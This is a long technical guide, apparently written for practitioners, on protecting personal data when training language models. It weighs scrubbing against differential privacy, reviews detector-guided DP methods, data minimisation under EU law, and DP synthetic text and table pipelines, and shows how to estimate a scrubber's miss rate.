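Scrubbing and DP each make a model less useful, but the 2023 experiment doesn't support the objection that using both might do twice the damage. DP raised perplexity from 9 to 14 on the original text but made no visible difference on scrubbed text, where perplexity was 16 with or without it.

This is probably because scrubbing and DP degrade the model in overlapping ways. When Lukas and colleagues masked the identifiers that the unprotected model generated, its perplexity rose to 14, the same as with DP. Much of what DP kept the model from learning may therefore have been names, dates and case numbers, which scrubbing removes anyway. But the results come from one small model and are rounded to whole numbers, so a modest extra loss in performance could easily have gone unnoticed.

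The more serious drawback may be the effect of scrubbing itself on the model's quality. In the Llama-2 experiment, scrubbing almost doubled perplexity, while DP raised it by only 6.5%. The guide's claim that scrubbing adds little burden is true of computation, but not always of quality. Li, Hong and colleagues found that scrubbing took 0.04 seconds per text, and an organisation has to do it only once. Ordinary training took 0.59 seconds per text, and training with DP took 1.2 times as long. But a low-precision scrubber can delete details that the model needs, such as the medicine doses that Presidio masked as dates.

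Placeholders could be a particular problem with DP. DP training preserves patterns that many records share, and after masking, "[PHONE]" is one of the most common patterns in the data. A DP model may therefore learn to write placeholders while losing rarer, more useful patterns. Fresh surrogates should work better, because each invented number occurs only once or twice and DP makes the model less likely to memorise it. The four-way experiment can't show whether they do, because it used only masks.

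For images, even the computational argument is weaker. The guide notes that software can easily strip a photo's location and creator from its metadata, but that finding personal details in the picture itself is hard.

### False assurance

A scrubbed dataset looks anonymous, so staff may share it more freely, and managers may mistakenly decide that they no longer need DP. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) ranked several ways of protecting training text by how much private information leaked, and scrubbing alone did worse than most of the others. The scrubber missed private facts that were not identifiers, such as the names of invented medicines.

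In one comparison, a model fine-tuned on scrubbed text even leaked more than one fine-tuned on the original. The paper suggests that uniform placeholders make texts more alike, which could make the remaining content easier to learn. The result wasn't consistent across the experiments, so it is only weak evidence that scrubbing can increase leakage. It is much better evidence that a model trained on scrubbed text can reveal things the people described in that text would want to keep private.

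The guide's remark about explaining DP strengthens this objection. Everyone understands "we removed the names", which makes it easy to overestimate the protection. But DP can also mislead people, since few customers would guess that ε = 8 allows an attacker's odds to rise almost 3,000-fold, or that the program might fail to enforce even that limit.

The objection is a good reason not to call scrubbed data anonymous, but it doesn't justify leaving Neil's number in the training file. The shop can keep the scrubbed emails under the same access rules as the originals and choose ε as if it had not scrubbed them. Scrubbing is then only extra protection, so overestimating the scrubber's recall does less harm.

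### Does strong DP make scrubbing redundant?

If DP worked well enough, a scrubber would add nothing. In *PrivCode*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) report results suggesting that it may. They planted five canaries (invented records for testing leakage) in a dataset of programming exercises. Each canary contained a different kind of identifier, such as a password or an email address, and they varied the number of copies.

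| Copies of each canary | Canaries leaked without DP | Canaries leaked with DP, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 0% |
| 100 | 75% | 0% |

The figures are averages over four models. With 100 copies, the formal guarantee for a canary weakens to ε = 400, which provides no meaningful protection, but none of the canaries leaked.

However, the attack was weak. Liu and colleagues gave the models ordinary programming tasks and searched the answers for canaries. They did not prompt the models with the start of a canary and ask for the rest, the method Diwan and colleagues used to extract repeated passages from VaultGemma, which has a lower ε. A canary also had to pass through two models to appear in an answer. A small model trained with DP wrote synthetic code, and the larger models being tested had trained only on a filtered selection of it.

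Lukas and colleagues point out that DP hides who contributed a text but doesn't account for whom the text is about, which helps show when the objection is right. They add that hiding the contributor is often enough, because people don't share sensitive information widely. If Joan's number occurs only in her own emails, user-level DP at ε = 1 leaves little risk in the model's output for scrubbing to remove. But if Neil's number is in 40 other people's emails, hiding any one of those people's contributions does almost nothing to protect him.

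Strong DP is also rare in practice for large models trained on text, and a program with a serious bug may provide no DP at all. If a bug removed all the noise from a run on scrubbed text, the result would resemble the scrubbed model in the 2023 experiment. Most identifiers would remain hidden, but membership inference would work again. If DP fails, scrubbing therefore still protects phone numbers fairly well but does little to stop someone finding out who was a patient. Scrubbing also protects customers from engineers who open the training file, which DP doesn't do at any ε.

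The objection does justify lighter scrubbing where DP is strong and few people can see the data. The shop could mask phone numbers and email addresses, which detectors find reliably and a support model rarely needs, and leave dates and quantities alone. The scrubber would then delete useful text less often.

### Letting a detector decide where the noise goes

DP-SGD treats a phone number and the word "parcel" alike, although few of the words in an email are private. Several researchers have tried to preserve model quality by using a detector to choose what to protect. This is a form of selective DP, whose guarantee covers only the parts of a record that a detector or a policy marks as sensitive.

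Just Fine-tune Twice (JFT), a method from 2022, does this in two stages:

1. Mask everything that the detector flags, and fine-tune on the masked text without noise.
2. Fine-tune again on the original text with DP-SGD.

The model learns ordinary language at full quality in stage one, so the noise in stage two has less to spoil. Liu and colleagues tested JFT at ε = 4 on models that write code. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval, a standard programming test:

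| Model | No DP | Ordinary DP | JFT | PrivCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.4 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 80.5 | 59.8 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 54.3 | 34.1 | 38.5 | 42.1 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 64.0 | 44.5 | 50.6 | 52.4 |

JFT beat ordinary DP on three of the four models, by three to six points. PrivCode, Liu and colleagues' own method, beat JFT on all four without a detector for private details. Its larger model is trained on synthetic code from a small DP model, never on the private code itself, and processing a DP output further doesn't weaken the guarantee.

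Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, proposed a short extra stage of training called ATDP. It gives each token a weight $w_t$ when computing an email's gradient:

$$g_i = \sum_{t} w_t\,\nabla \ell_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the model's error on token $t$. Flagged tokens and very common words have a weight of 1, and the rest have a weight of about 0.2. The program then clips the gradient and adds noise as in ordinary DP-SGD, with noise that grows from one pass to the next until it reaches a ceiling and resets.

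The method adds noise to all the parameters equally. The weights only change which words most influence each update, although Yu and colleagues describe this as concentrating noise on sensitive tokens. They argue that a few very noisy updates disrupt what the model has memorised without moving its parameters far from their starting values. They acknowledge that the choice of weights needs more theoretical support.

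To test the method, they planted "My ID is 341752" ten times in a set of customer-service conversations and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on them. They then ranked the planted number among all million six-digit numbers by the probability the model assigned it. The ranks below are calculated from the exposure scores they report. A rank near 500,000 means that the ranking does not help identify the number.

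| Training | Perplexity | Rank of the real number | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 3.36 | 270 | 1× |
| Masked text only | 4.47 | 10,000 | 1× |
| Masked text, then ATDP | 5.20 | 240,000 | 4× |
| JFT | 3.78 | 38,000 | 34× |
| Ordinary DP-SGD | 8.31 | 500,000 | 33× |

ATDP had much better perplexity than DP-SGD and took about an eighth of the computing time, so it looks like a good compromise. But the table doesn't show how well ATDP protects an identifier that the detector misses, which is the case that matters most. Yu and colleagues assumed that the detector had labelled the planted number correctly when ATDP ran, but had missed it in the row for masked text alone.

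Etuk and Matrawy (2025), in *SA-ADP*, a draft, go further and set the noise separately for each token. A language model finds the identifiers, and each type gets a score from 0 to 1 for how rare it is, whether someone could link it to other data, and whether privacy law covers it:

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{rarity} + 0.3 \times \text{linkable} + 0.3 \times \text{legally protected}.$$

If phone numbers make up a fifth of the identifiers in the shop's emails, their rarity is 0.8 and their score is 0.92. Tokens with scores above 0.5 get a noise multiplier of 3, those with lower scores get 2, and tokens that the detector doesn't flag get no noise. "The only pharmacist in Aldersby" would probably get noise for the town and none for the job.

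On text from Wikipedia, a GPT-2 model trained this way had a perplexity of 3.05, compared with 2.95 without protection and 20.17 with DP-SGD. Etuk and Matrawy also report an ε of 0.77, compared with 2.77 for DP-SGD. The lower ε can't be a stronger guarantee in the usual sense, because DP has to hide any change to a record, and a change to a word that gets no noise remains fully exposed. They did not attack the models, so the results show that the method preserves quality but not that it prevents leaks.

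All these methods depend on the detector in a way that scrubbing followed by ordinary DP does not:

| Design | If the detector finds an identifier | If the detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing only | Removed | No guarantee |
| Ordinary DP only | Covered by DP | Covered by DP |
| Scrubbing, then ordinary DP | Removed | Covered by DP |
| JFT | Covered by DP | Learned without noise in stage one |
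| Masked text, then ATDP | Covered by DP | Learned without noise before ATDP starts |
| SA-ADP | Gets noise | Gets no noise |

For JFT and for ATDP after masking, the published ε covers only the stages that add noise. If the detector misses Neil's number and stage one trains on it, later noise may make the number harder to extract but can't restore a guarantee. The same is true of everything the detector leaves in on purpose, so an attacker may still be able to tell whether a record was in the training data.

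Yu and colleagues had people and GPT-4o check a 1% sample of sentences during training, and they admit that protection weakens when the detector fails. Suppose a detector finds 950 of the 1,000 names in the shop's emails. With any of the three detector-guided methods, the other 50 have no formal protection. If the shop instead scrubs with the same detector and then trains with ordinary DP, the full DP guarantee still covers those 50 names, though it is weaker for a name that several customers mention.

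## Data minimisation: using less personal data in the first place

Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and using only the personal data that a purpose needs. The 50 names that the detector missed can leak only because the shop trained on the emails that contain them. Scrubbing is one way to minimise data, but it happens late, after the shop has stored the original emails. Differential privacy limits what leaks from the training data, whether or not training needed that data.

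In the EU, minimisation is a legal duty. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applies this to AI in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Under the draft, developers may train on large volumes of data, but they may not process personal data that the model doesn't need, and they should assess what it needs before they start collecting. The draft doesn't cover data that an organisation already holds, such as the shop's emails, but Article 5 does.

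How much the rule excludes depends on the purpose. Training a model to answer questions about late parcels doesn't require information about Joan's cardiologist, whereas almost any text might help train a general-purpose assistant. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, gives companies less freedom to choose the purpose. It limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer asked for. Joan asked for a blood-pressure monitor, and training a model isn't obviously part of providing one.

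### Testing the difference on a birth date

Suppose the shop's purchase model needs only a rough age. Joan's birth date is 14 February 1971, and the shop could handle it in four ways:

| What the shop does | In its database | In the training file | What the model can learn about age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks the date | Exact date | No date | Nothing |
| Trains on the date with DP | Exact date | Exact date | Patterns that many customers share |
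| Converts the date before training | Exact date | 1970s | Patterns by decade |
| Asks customers only for their decade of birth | 1970s | 1970s | Patterns by decade |

Masking protects the date in the training file but makes the model useless for this purpose. DP keeps the model useful, but engineers and thieves can still read the exact date. Only the last option keeps the date out of the shop's database.

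Recording only the decade of birth also makes Joan much harder to single out. An area with 10,000 residents has an average of 0.17 people for each of the 58,400 combinations of sex and exact birth date. With decades, there are only 16 combinations, with an average of 625 people each. An age band such as "50–59" would work equally well at first, but Joan's would be wrong by 2031.

### Five places to use less data

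**Collection.** If the shop never asks for a birth date, no thief can steal it and no court can order the shop to hand it over. Scrubbing and DP don't reduce either risk, because both leave the original database unchanged. Free text is harder to limit because customers volunteer personal details, as Joan did with her brother's number and her medical plans. A form with a box for the order number and a menu of common problems would collect less, although some customers would still put personal details in the comments.

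*Mitigating Privacy Risks*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, recommends minimising personal data first, then replacing real data with synthetic data, and scrubbing only when real data is unavoidable. The EDPB also tells developers to consider synthetic data before they collect anything. Synthetic data helps the shop only if it can write realistic support emails without basing them on its customers' emails.

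For web data, the EDPB suggests leaving out sites used mainly by minors, pages behind a login, and sites that refuse crawlers through a robots.txt file, which lists the pages a crawler should not visit. It also suggests filtering out categories such as bank transactions and location data if the model doesn't need them.

The shop could drop whole emails that are dense with identifiers, like Joan's, which has six in 58 words. Suppose the densest tenth of the emails contain half of the shop's million identifiers. Dropping them would cut the expected number of missed identifiers from 19,600 to 9,800. It would also remove any descriptions in them like "the only pharmacist in Aldersby", which a scrubber leaves in and DP doesn't hide from someone reading the training file. But the shop would probably use its detector to find the dense emails, so it would keep an email full of names that the detector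 doesn't recognise.

Some documents are easier to detect than the identifiers in them. For example, CommonPool's makers could have removed many résumés with the kind of keyword search that its auditors used, without detecting any names.

**Duplicates.** Replies to a support email usually quote it, so a five-message conversation can contain Joan's number five times. Software can remove the quoted copies without recognising the number as private, so deduplication is a useful backup for a scrubber that misses the same format every time. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that language models generated sequences that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as sequences that appeared once. That is a far steeper rise than Lukas and colleagues found for identifiers. Deduplication wouldn't help Neil much, though,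 because his 40 neighbours each gave his number in a differently worded email.

Deduplication can interfere with DP. Removing exact copies is safe if the privacy unit is one email, because deleting an email from the data removes at most one text from the deduplicated set. Removing near-duplicates can cause larger changes. Suppose email B resembles both A and C, but A and C don't resemble each other. A program that works through them in order keeps A, drops B and keeps C. Without A, it would keep B and drop C. Deleting one email has then changed three texts in the deduplicated set, so an ε calculated for a change of one text no longer applies.

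**Sampling.** If the shop trains on a random tenth of its emails, the other 90% can't leak from the model or the training file. Neither scrubbing nor DP can promise a customer that the shop didn't use her email at all. Sampling also reduces repetition. Of the 40 emails with Neil's number, the shop would use four on average, although the chance that it uses none is only

$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015.$$

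DP works best with plenty of data, so cutting records has a drawback. With a tenth of the emails and the same settings, each training step uses about 100 emails instead of 1,000, while the noise stays the same size. The ε is unchanged, but the signal is ten times weaker relative to the noise. A shop that plans to use DP should therefore be more reluctant to cut records than to cut fields.

Deleting old emails reduces how many a thief can steal. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 emails a year. If it keeps them for five years, a thief who copies the ticketing system gets 500,000. If it deletes them after six months, the thief gets about 50,000. Removing identifiers from the training data and training the model with differential privacy wouldn't change either number.

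Once the shop deletes its emails, it can't run a better scrubber over them or check whether a suspicious output came from a real customer. Deletion also doesn't undo training. The EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, which is a good reason to remove unnecessary data before training.

### What developers report

Large developers describe their exclusions in general terms. In the model card for Gemma 3 (2025), Google reports using automated techniques to filter out certain personal information and other sensitive data. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) also describes filtering to reduce personal information in the training data. Anthropic gives more detail about sources in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), where it reports that its crawler follows robots.txt and skips pages that need a password or login, and that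 the company removes duplicates. None of these documents gives a recall figure or estimates how much personal data remains, so outsiders can't tell whose filtering works best.

Companies can also keep data longer when they want it for training. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if the consumers allowed training on them. The limit stayed at 30 days for people who declined.

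### The case against strict minimisation

Developers often can't know in advance which data will help. The shop might discard exact birth dates and never discover that customers buy more in the week of their birthday. It can test this quickly by training on a few thousand records with and without the field, and drop the field if predictions don't improve. This works less well for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list its uses beforehand. For such models, the EDPB recommends that developers describe the objective of the work, including whether it is commercial or scientific, but a purpose that broad rules out very little data as unnecessary.

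Companies that scrape the web may not know what they have collected. The EDPB concedes that it is "not obvious" how they can show compliance for such datasets, but still requires them to. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on a legal blog, welcomes the EDPB's candour but objects that its requirements don't always take these limits into account.

The EDPB offers a partial answer for especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Developers should filter it out before collection, delete what gets through as soon as they find it, and test the model for leaks. If they do, they may be able to rely on a 2019 ruling about search engines, in which the EU's Court of Justice limited an operator's duties to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". This gives them little certainty, because each developer has to analyse its own case and be able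 to show that the ruling applies. The objection is much weaker for the shop, which designs its own forms and can inspect its own emails.

Minimisation can also remove small groups. If 100 of the shop's 100,000 emails are in Welsh, a 10% sample contains about ten, probably too few to learn from. The shop could keep all 100 and a tenth of the rest, or 10,090 in total. But then every Welsh email is in the training data, so the smallest group bears the most risk. DP won't fully solve this, because it also makes patterns in small groups harder to learn.

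Fairness tests can need fields that minimisation would remove. Xiao and colleagues needed the race recorded on mortgage applications to show that scrubbers miss some racial groups' names more often. However, they put the names into a separate test set of 100 notes, and no scrubber had to train on anyone's race. The shop could likewise ask volunteers for sensitive details, keep those in a small test file with restricted access, and set a date for deleting it. This answers most of the objection, although volunteers may not resemble the customers who decline.

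### When scrubbed data is still personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong incentive to claim that their scrubbed data is anonymous. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) gives three criteria for checking this: nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer things about the person from it. Data counts as anonymous if it meets all three, and needs further analysis if it doesn't. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026).

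Under the EDPB's test, a person is identifiable, even if unnamed, if someone could distinguish them from others by means reasonably likely to be used, in a way that allows them to be treated differently. Someone described as "the only pharmacist" in a town may well meet that test even if the town's name is masked. The cost of the attack matters too, and Li's attempts to identify scientists from redacted interviews cost less than 50 cents each. As such attacks get cheaper, text that was anonymous when the shop scrubbed it may become personal data again.

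Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The EDPB describes an online retailer that sends extracts from customer records to an agency for analysis. The agency works on the retailer's behalf, so the data is personal for both, even if the agency can't identify anyone. An independent research institute that receives patient data from a hospital and chooses its own purposes can judge from its own position whether the patients are identifiable. A laboratory that the shop hires to train its model would be in the same position as the agency.

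A sender still has its own duties when the data it passes on is anonymous for the recipient. In the Banco Popular case, the Single Resolution Board argued that it didn't have to tell people about Deloitte if Deloitte couldn't identify them. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), explains that the duty arises when the Board collects the comments, and at that point the Board can identify their writers. By the same reasoning, the shop should tell Joan who will receive her emails, however well it scrubs them first.

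Scrubbing also has less legal benefit if an organisation keeps the originals. The EDPB notes that making an anonymous copy without deleting the original does not help meet the storage limitation rule, which bars keeping personal data longer than necessary.

### When a trained model is personal data

According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is not always anonymous just because it contains parameters instead of customer records. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it directly and the chance of obtaining that data through queries must both be insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, and may demand more testing for a public model than for one that only employees can reach.

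This standard is hard to meet because it applies to every person, not to the average. In the 2023 experiment by Lukas and colleagues, the model trained with DP alone still leaked 3% of identifiers, so it would probably fail. Combining scrubbing with DP did better, but the model isn't anonymous if even one phone number that scrubbing missed, like Neil's, can still be extracted.

Minimisation helps a developer make its case to regulators, but no single measure is decisive. The EDPB tells regulators to look at how the developer chose its sources, how it reduced and filtered personal data, whether it used techniques such as DP, and what it did about the model's outputs.

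If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. According to the EDPB, this holds even if the developer trained the model unlawfully. If the model isn't anonymous, unlawful training can make its later use unlawful too.

### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act and the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act amendments on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and the European Parliament approved it in June. The GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

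The Commission wanted the GDPR to say that data isn't personal for every holder just because someone else could identify the person. EU governments rejected that change in October. The harder dispute is over AI training. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that governments had removed an article recognising AI development as a legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds for using personal data without consent. The governments' October text again includes such an article. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, argues that it would let companies use practically any personal data for AI with no real safeguards. White describes the same changes more mildly, as clarifying the legal ground and the need for safeguards.

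noyb's reading may be too pessimistic about minimisation. A legal ground for using data and the duty to use no more than necessary are separate requirements, so recognising the first doesn't abolish the second. But if the law treats AI development as a legitimate purpose in general, companies will find it easier to argue that they need more data.

Parliament has yet to settle its own position, and negotiations will not start until it does, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members on the GDPR and online tracking. The existing GDPR still applies for now.

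## Building and testing a pipeline that uses both

An organisation that wants both protections can work in this order: drop the data it doesn't need, limit how much each person contributes, scrub what is left, train with DP, and test the result before releasing anything. The shop should limit contributions before it scrubs, so that it doesn't scrub emails it will throw away. To limit contributions, it also needs to know who wrote each email, which is harder once the names are gone. The shop can attach a random customer code to each email, keep the code out of the text the model sees, and delete it after training.

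### What keeps the DP guarantee valid

The ε calculated for training also applies to the raw emails the shop collected, provided every earlier step processes each customer's emails separately, because two collections that differ only in Joan's emails will then differ only in her emails after scrubbing. This also holds when the software replaces identifiers with random surrogates, as long as it draws them independently for each customer.

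If a step lets Joan's emails change other customers' emails, the calculated ε is too low. The table sorts some common steps, with a whole customer as the privacy unit.

| Step before training | Can Joan's data change other customers' emails? |
|---|---|
| Applying fixed patterns, or a detector trained on other data | No |
| Searching Joan's emails for the name in her own customer record | No |
| Using one surrogate for Neil throughout Joan's emails | No |
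| Removing quoted copies of Joan's own earlier emails | No |
| Masking any number that several customers mention | Yes |
| Removing near-duplicates across customers | Yes |
| Rejecting surrogates that match a real customer's name | Yes |
| Training the detector on the shop's own emails | Yes |

The shop should draw surrogates from a public list of names and accept that some will occasionally match real customers. If the software rejected those matches, it would avoid "Joan Pettifer" in everyone's emails only because Joan is a customer.

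Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, measured how badly deduplication can break a differential privacy guarantee. They picked one image from a standard dataset of small images and added 256 altered copies, each similar enough to the original to count as its duplicate but not similar enough to the other copies to count as theirs. Whether the original was included therefore changed whether deduplication removed the copies. They trained 128 models with DP-SGD and attacked them to see whether the original had been in the dataset. Runs with a calculated ε of 1, 1.5 and 3 had a true ε of at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively.

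These figures are close to a worst case because the researchers planted the copies on purpose. But DP is supposed to hold in the worst case, and anyone can send near-identical emails to a support desk.

In *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) describe several options for an organisation that needs such a step. The organisation can base the step on public data, or make it differentially private, which adds noise and more code that could contain bugs. It can also treat all the records that one person might affect as a group, but the group could be the whole dataset. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf instead leave the step unchanged and calculate the extra privacy loss it causes. This loss stays small if one record can affect only a few others, or can change them only slightly. For the shop, it is simpler to deduplicate within each customer's emails and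 leave any other duplicates in place.

### From support emails to synthetic ones

The shop could release the model it trains, or use the model to write synthetic emails and release only those. Staff can read synthetic emails, and other teams can train on them without touching the originals. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, fine-tuning with DP gives the best synthetic text if the organisation has enough data and computing power. The shop might proceed as follows:

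1. **Limit contributions.** Keep at most ten emails from each customer, chosen at random. If the shop instead sets the limit at the median number of emails per customer, it is using private data to choose the limit. One customer can barely move a median, but a number fixed in advance avoids the question.
2. **Scrub with surrogates.** Replace Joan's name, number and address with invented ones. Suppose the scrubber misses Neil's number because Joan wrote part of it in words.
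3. **Fine-tune with DP.** Train an existing language model on the scrubbed emails with a guarantee of, say, ε = 4 for each customer.
4. **Generate.** Prompt the model with a general instruction such as "Write an email to an online shop's support desk", and do this 100,000 times. If staff paste a real email into the prompt as an example, the guarantee doesn't cover what the model copies from it.
5. **Filter the output.** Delete garbled emails and run a different scrubber from the one in step 2 over the rest.

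Filtering in step 5 costs no privacy, because it uses only the model's output. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be steps 1 to 4 and $g$ the filter. The filtered output falls in a set $S$ exactly when the unfiltered output falls in $g^{-1}(S)$, the set of outputs that the filter turns into members of $S$. So for collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one customer,

$$\Pr[g(\mathcal{M}(D)) \in S] = \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in g^{-1}(S)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in g^{-1}(S)] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(\mathcal{M}(D')) \in S] + \delta.$$

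The shop can therefore filter as often and as strictly as it likes, and generate any number of emails from the same model.

This works only if $g$ is the same function for both collections. A filter that compares each synthetic email with the real ones and deletes any matches is a different function when Joan's emails are missing, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The filter can also reveal the text it blocks. Debenedetti and colleagues added a filter to GPT-Neo language models that blocked 1,000 secret cryptographic keys, none of which the models had trained on. They recovered about 90% of the keys by using roughly 340,000 queries to test which continuations the filter refused. Nobody can query a fixed file of synthetic emails this way, so the practical risk for the shop would be much smaller, but the shop could no longer claim ε = 4.

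DP fine-tuning still requires a program to read the private emails in full. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends doing this in an isolated environment that runs only reviewed code, and deleting the intermediate files automatically. *DP-RFT* (2026) describes how to train the generator without showing it the private text. A language model writes candidate texts, each private example votes for the nearest candidates, and the model learns from the votes after DP protects them. On news articles, meeting transcripts and medical abstracts, this method closed the quality gap between earlier voting methods and DP fine-tuning. It could suit a business whose emails belong to a client that won't let an outside model train on them.

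Each new release weakens the customers' privacy protection. If the shop publishes a new synthetic dataset every month at ε = 4, a customer who writes every month is protected only at ε = 48 for the year. The loss is less obvious if the shop trains a model on January's synthetic emails and then fine-tunes it with DP on February's real ones. Joan may have written in both months, but checking the two sets for duplicates wouldn't reveal that. The guide suggests recording the source, method, privacy unit and contributing customers for every synthetic dataset, though it describes a guarantee that covers all uses of a person's data as impractical for now.

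### From the customer table to a synthetic table

For a table, the shop doesn't need a language model. It can count how many customers have each combination of values, add noise to the counts, and generate rows that fit the noisy counts. *Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) describes how this approach won a competition run by the US standards agency, and similar methods still dominate DP synthesis of tables.

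The shop starts by dropping the customer number, name and phone columns, and sends the staff notes through the text pipeline or drops them too. It then lists the values that each remaining column may contain, without looking at the customers' data:

| Column | Allowed values | Where the list comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decade of birth | 1900s to 2020s, or unknown | The calendar |
| Sex | F, M, or unknown | The shop's form |
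| Postcode area | All areas in the country | A public list |
| Last purchase | All product groups | The shop's catalogue |

Many programs that generate synthetic data read the range of values from the private data, which can expose unusual people. Suppose a shop's oldest customer is 107 and the next oldest is 96. If the software takes its age range from the customer table, a synthetic customer aged 105 shows that the 107-year-old is in the data.

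In *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of each column's range affects privacy, using a table of 4,898 wines. They targeted a wine with two extreme measurements, 289 and 440; the next highest values were 146.5 and 366.5. They generated hundreds of synthetic tables from the data with and without that wine, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. When the software read the range from the data, the attack was almost always right, even though the later steps used DP at ε = 1. When the researchers supplied the range or estimated it with DP, the attack did no better than guessing, with one exception. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), a related study, found that estimating the range with DP made the synthetic data 2.5% to 8% less useful on average, a loss that a public list of ranges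 avoids.

Filling in a customer's missing age with the average of the other customers' ages makes that customer's row depend on everyone else's. Allowing "unknown" as a value avoids this.

The shop next chooses which combinations of columns to count, such as decade of birth with product group, and postcode area with product group. The synthetic data may not preserve patterns that these counts don't capture. The shop can base this choice on its knowledge of the business or on public data. If it uses the customers' data, this step needs DP as well.

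Adding Joan's row increases one count by 1 in each table of counts, which makes the noise easy to calculate. For $k$ tables with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every count, the method that McKenna and colleagues use gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{k}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

With ten tables and δ = 1/100,000, a $\sigma$ of about 15.5 gives ε = 1. How much this noise matters depends on how finely the shop divides its customers. If it counts 100,000 customers across 3,000 postcode districts and 500 products, there are 1.5 million cells, and almost all the true counts are 0 or 1. If it uses 120 broader areas and 20 product groups, there are 2,400 cells with an average of about 42 customers each, so many of the larger counts can be distinguished from the noise.

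Software then looks for a set of probabilities that fits all the noisy counts as closely as possible. McKenna and colleagues give an example with 1,000 people from the 1940 US census and much heavier noise, with a standard deviation of 50:

| Sex | In the labour force? | True count | Noisy count | Count after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Not recorded | 156 | 132 | 125 |
| M | No | 65 | 125 | 122 |
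| M | Yes | 316 | 244 | 255 |
| F | Not recorded | 158 | 174 | 166 |
| F | No | 282 | 318 | 315 |
| F | Yes | 23 | −21 | 0 |

Fitting removes the impossible count of −21 and makes this table consistent with another that counts people by labour force status and school attendance. The noisy tables implied 443 and 458 people outside the labour force, and both fitted tables give 437. The total error in the counts above falls from 251 to 213.

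Finally, the software generates rows that match the fitted counts. Fitting and generating don't use the original table, so they add no privacy loss, however much computation they take. Estimates for combinations that nobody counted can still be badly wrong. In the census example, 30 women were outside the labour force and at school, but the fitted model estimated 116.

### Why a column of names is useless here

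Suppose the shop forgot to drop the name column, and all its 100,000 customers have different names. The software can't take its list of allowed names from the table, since that would reveal who is a customer. It would have to use a public list, such as a list of a million names that happens to include every customer. The true count is then 1 for each customer's name and 0 for every other name.

The noise has a standard deviation of 15.5, which hides this difference. McKenna and colleagues remove values whose noisy counts fall below a threshold. If the threshold is three standard deviations, or 46.5, about 0.17% of the customers' names pass, compared with 0.13% of the others. That is about 167 customers and 1,215 non-customers. Customers make up 12% of the names that pass, barely more than the 10% in the original list.

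The column is therefore of no use to the method. It also uses part of the privacy budget, so including it as an eleventh table of counts requires about 5% more noise in each of the others. A name shared by hundreds of customers could survive the noise, but it wouldn't identify any one of them. The shop loses nothing by dropping the column, and doing so protects it if a bug makes the noise fail.

### Measuring what the scrubber misses

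The shop can't rely on a published recall figure, because its customers write differently from the people in the benchmark. It should take a random sample of its own emails, have people mark every identifier by hand, and then run the scrubber on the same emails. The people should label the original text without seeing the scrubber's output, which might lead them to overlook the identifiers it missed. Two people who label separately will catch more identifiers than one person would.

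Suppose the sample contains 3,000 identifiers and the scrubber finds them all. If its true miss rate were $p$ and misses were independent, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3{,}000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3{,}000} \approx 0.001,$$

so the shop can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. Among a million identifiers, that still allows up to 1,000 misses. If the scrubber had missed 12 of the 3,000, the estimate would be 0.4% and the upper limit about 0.65%.

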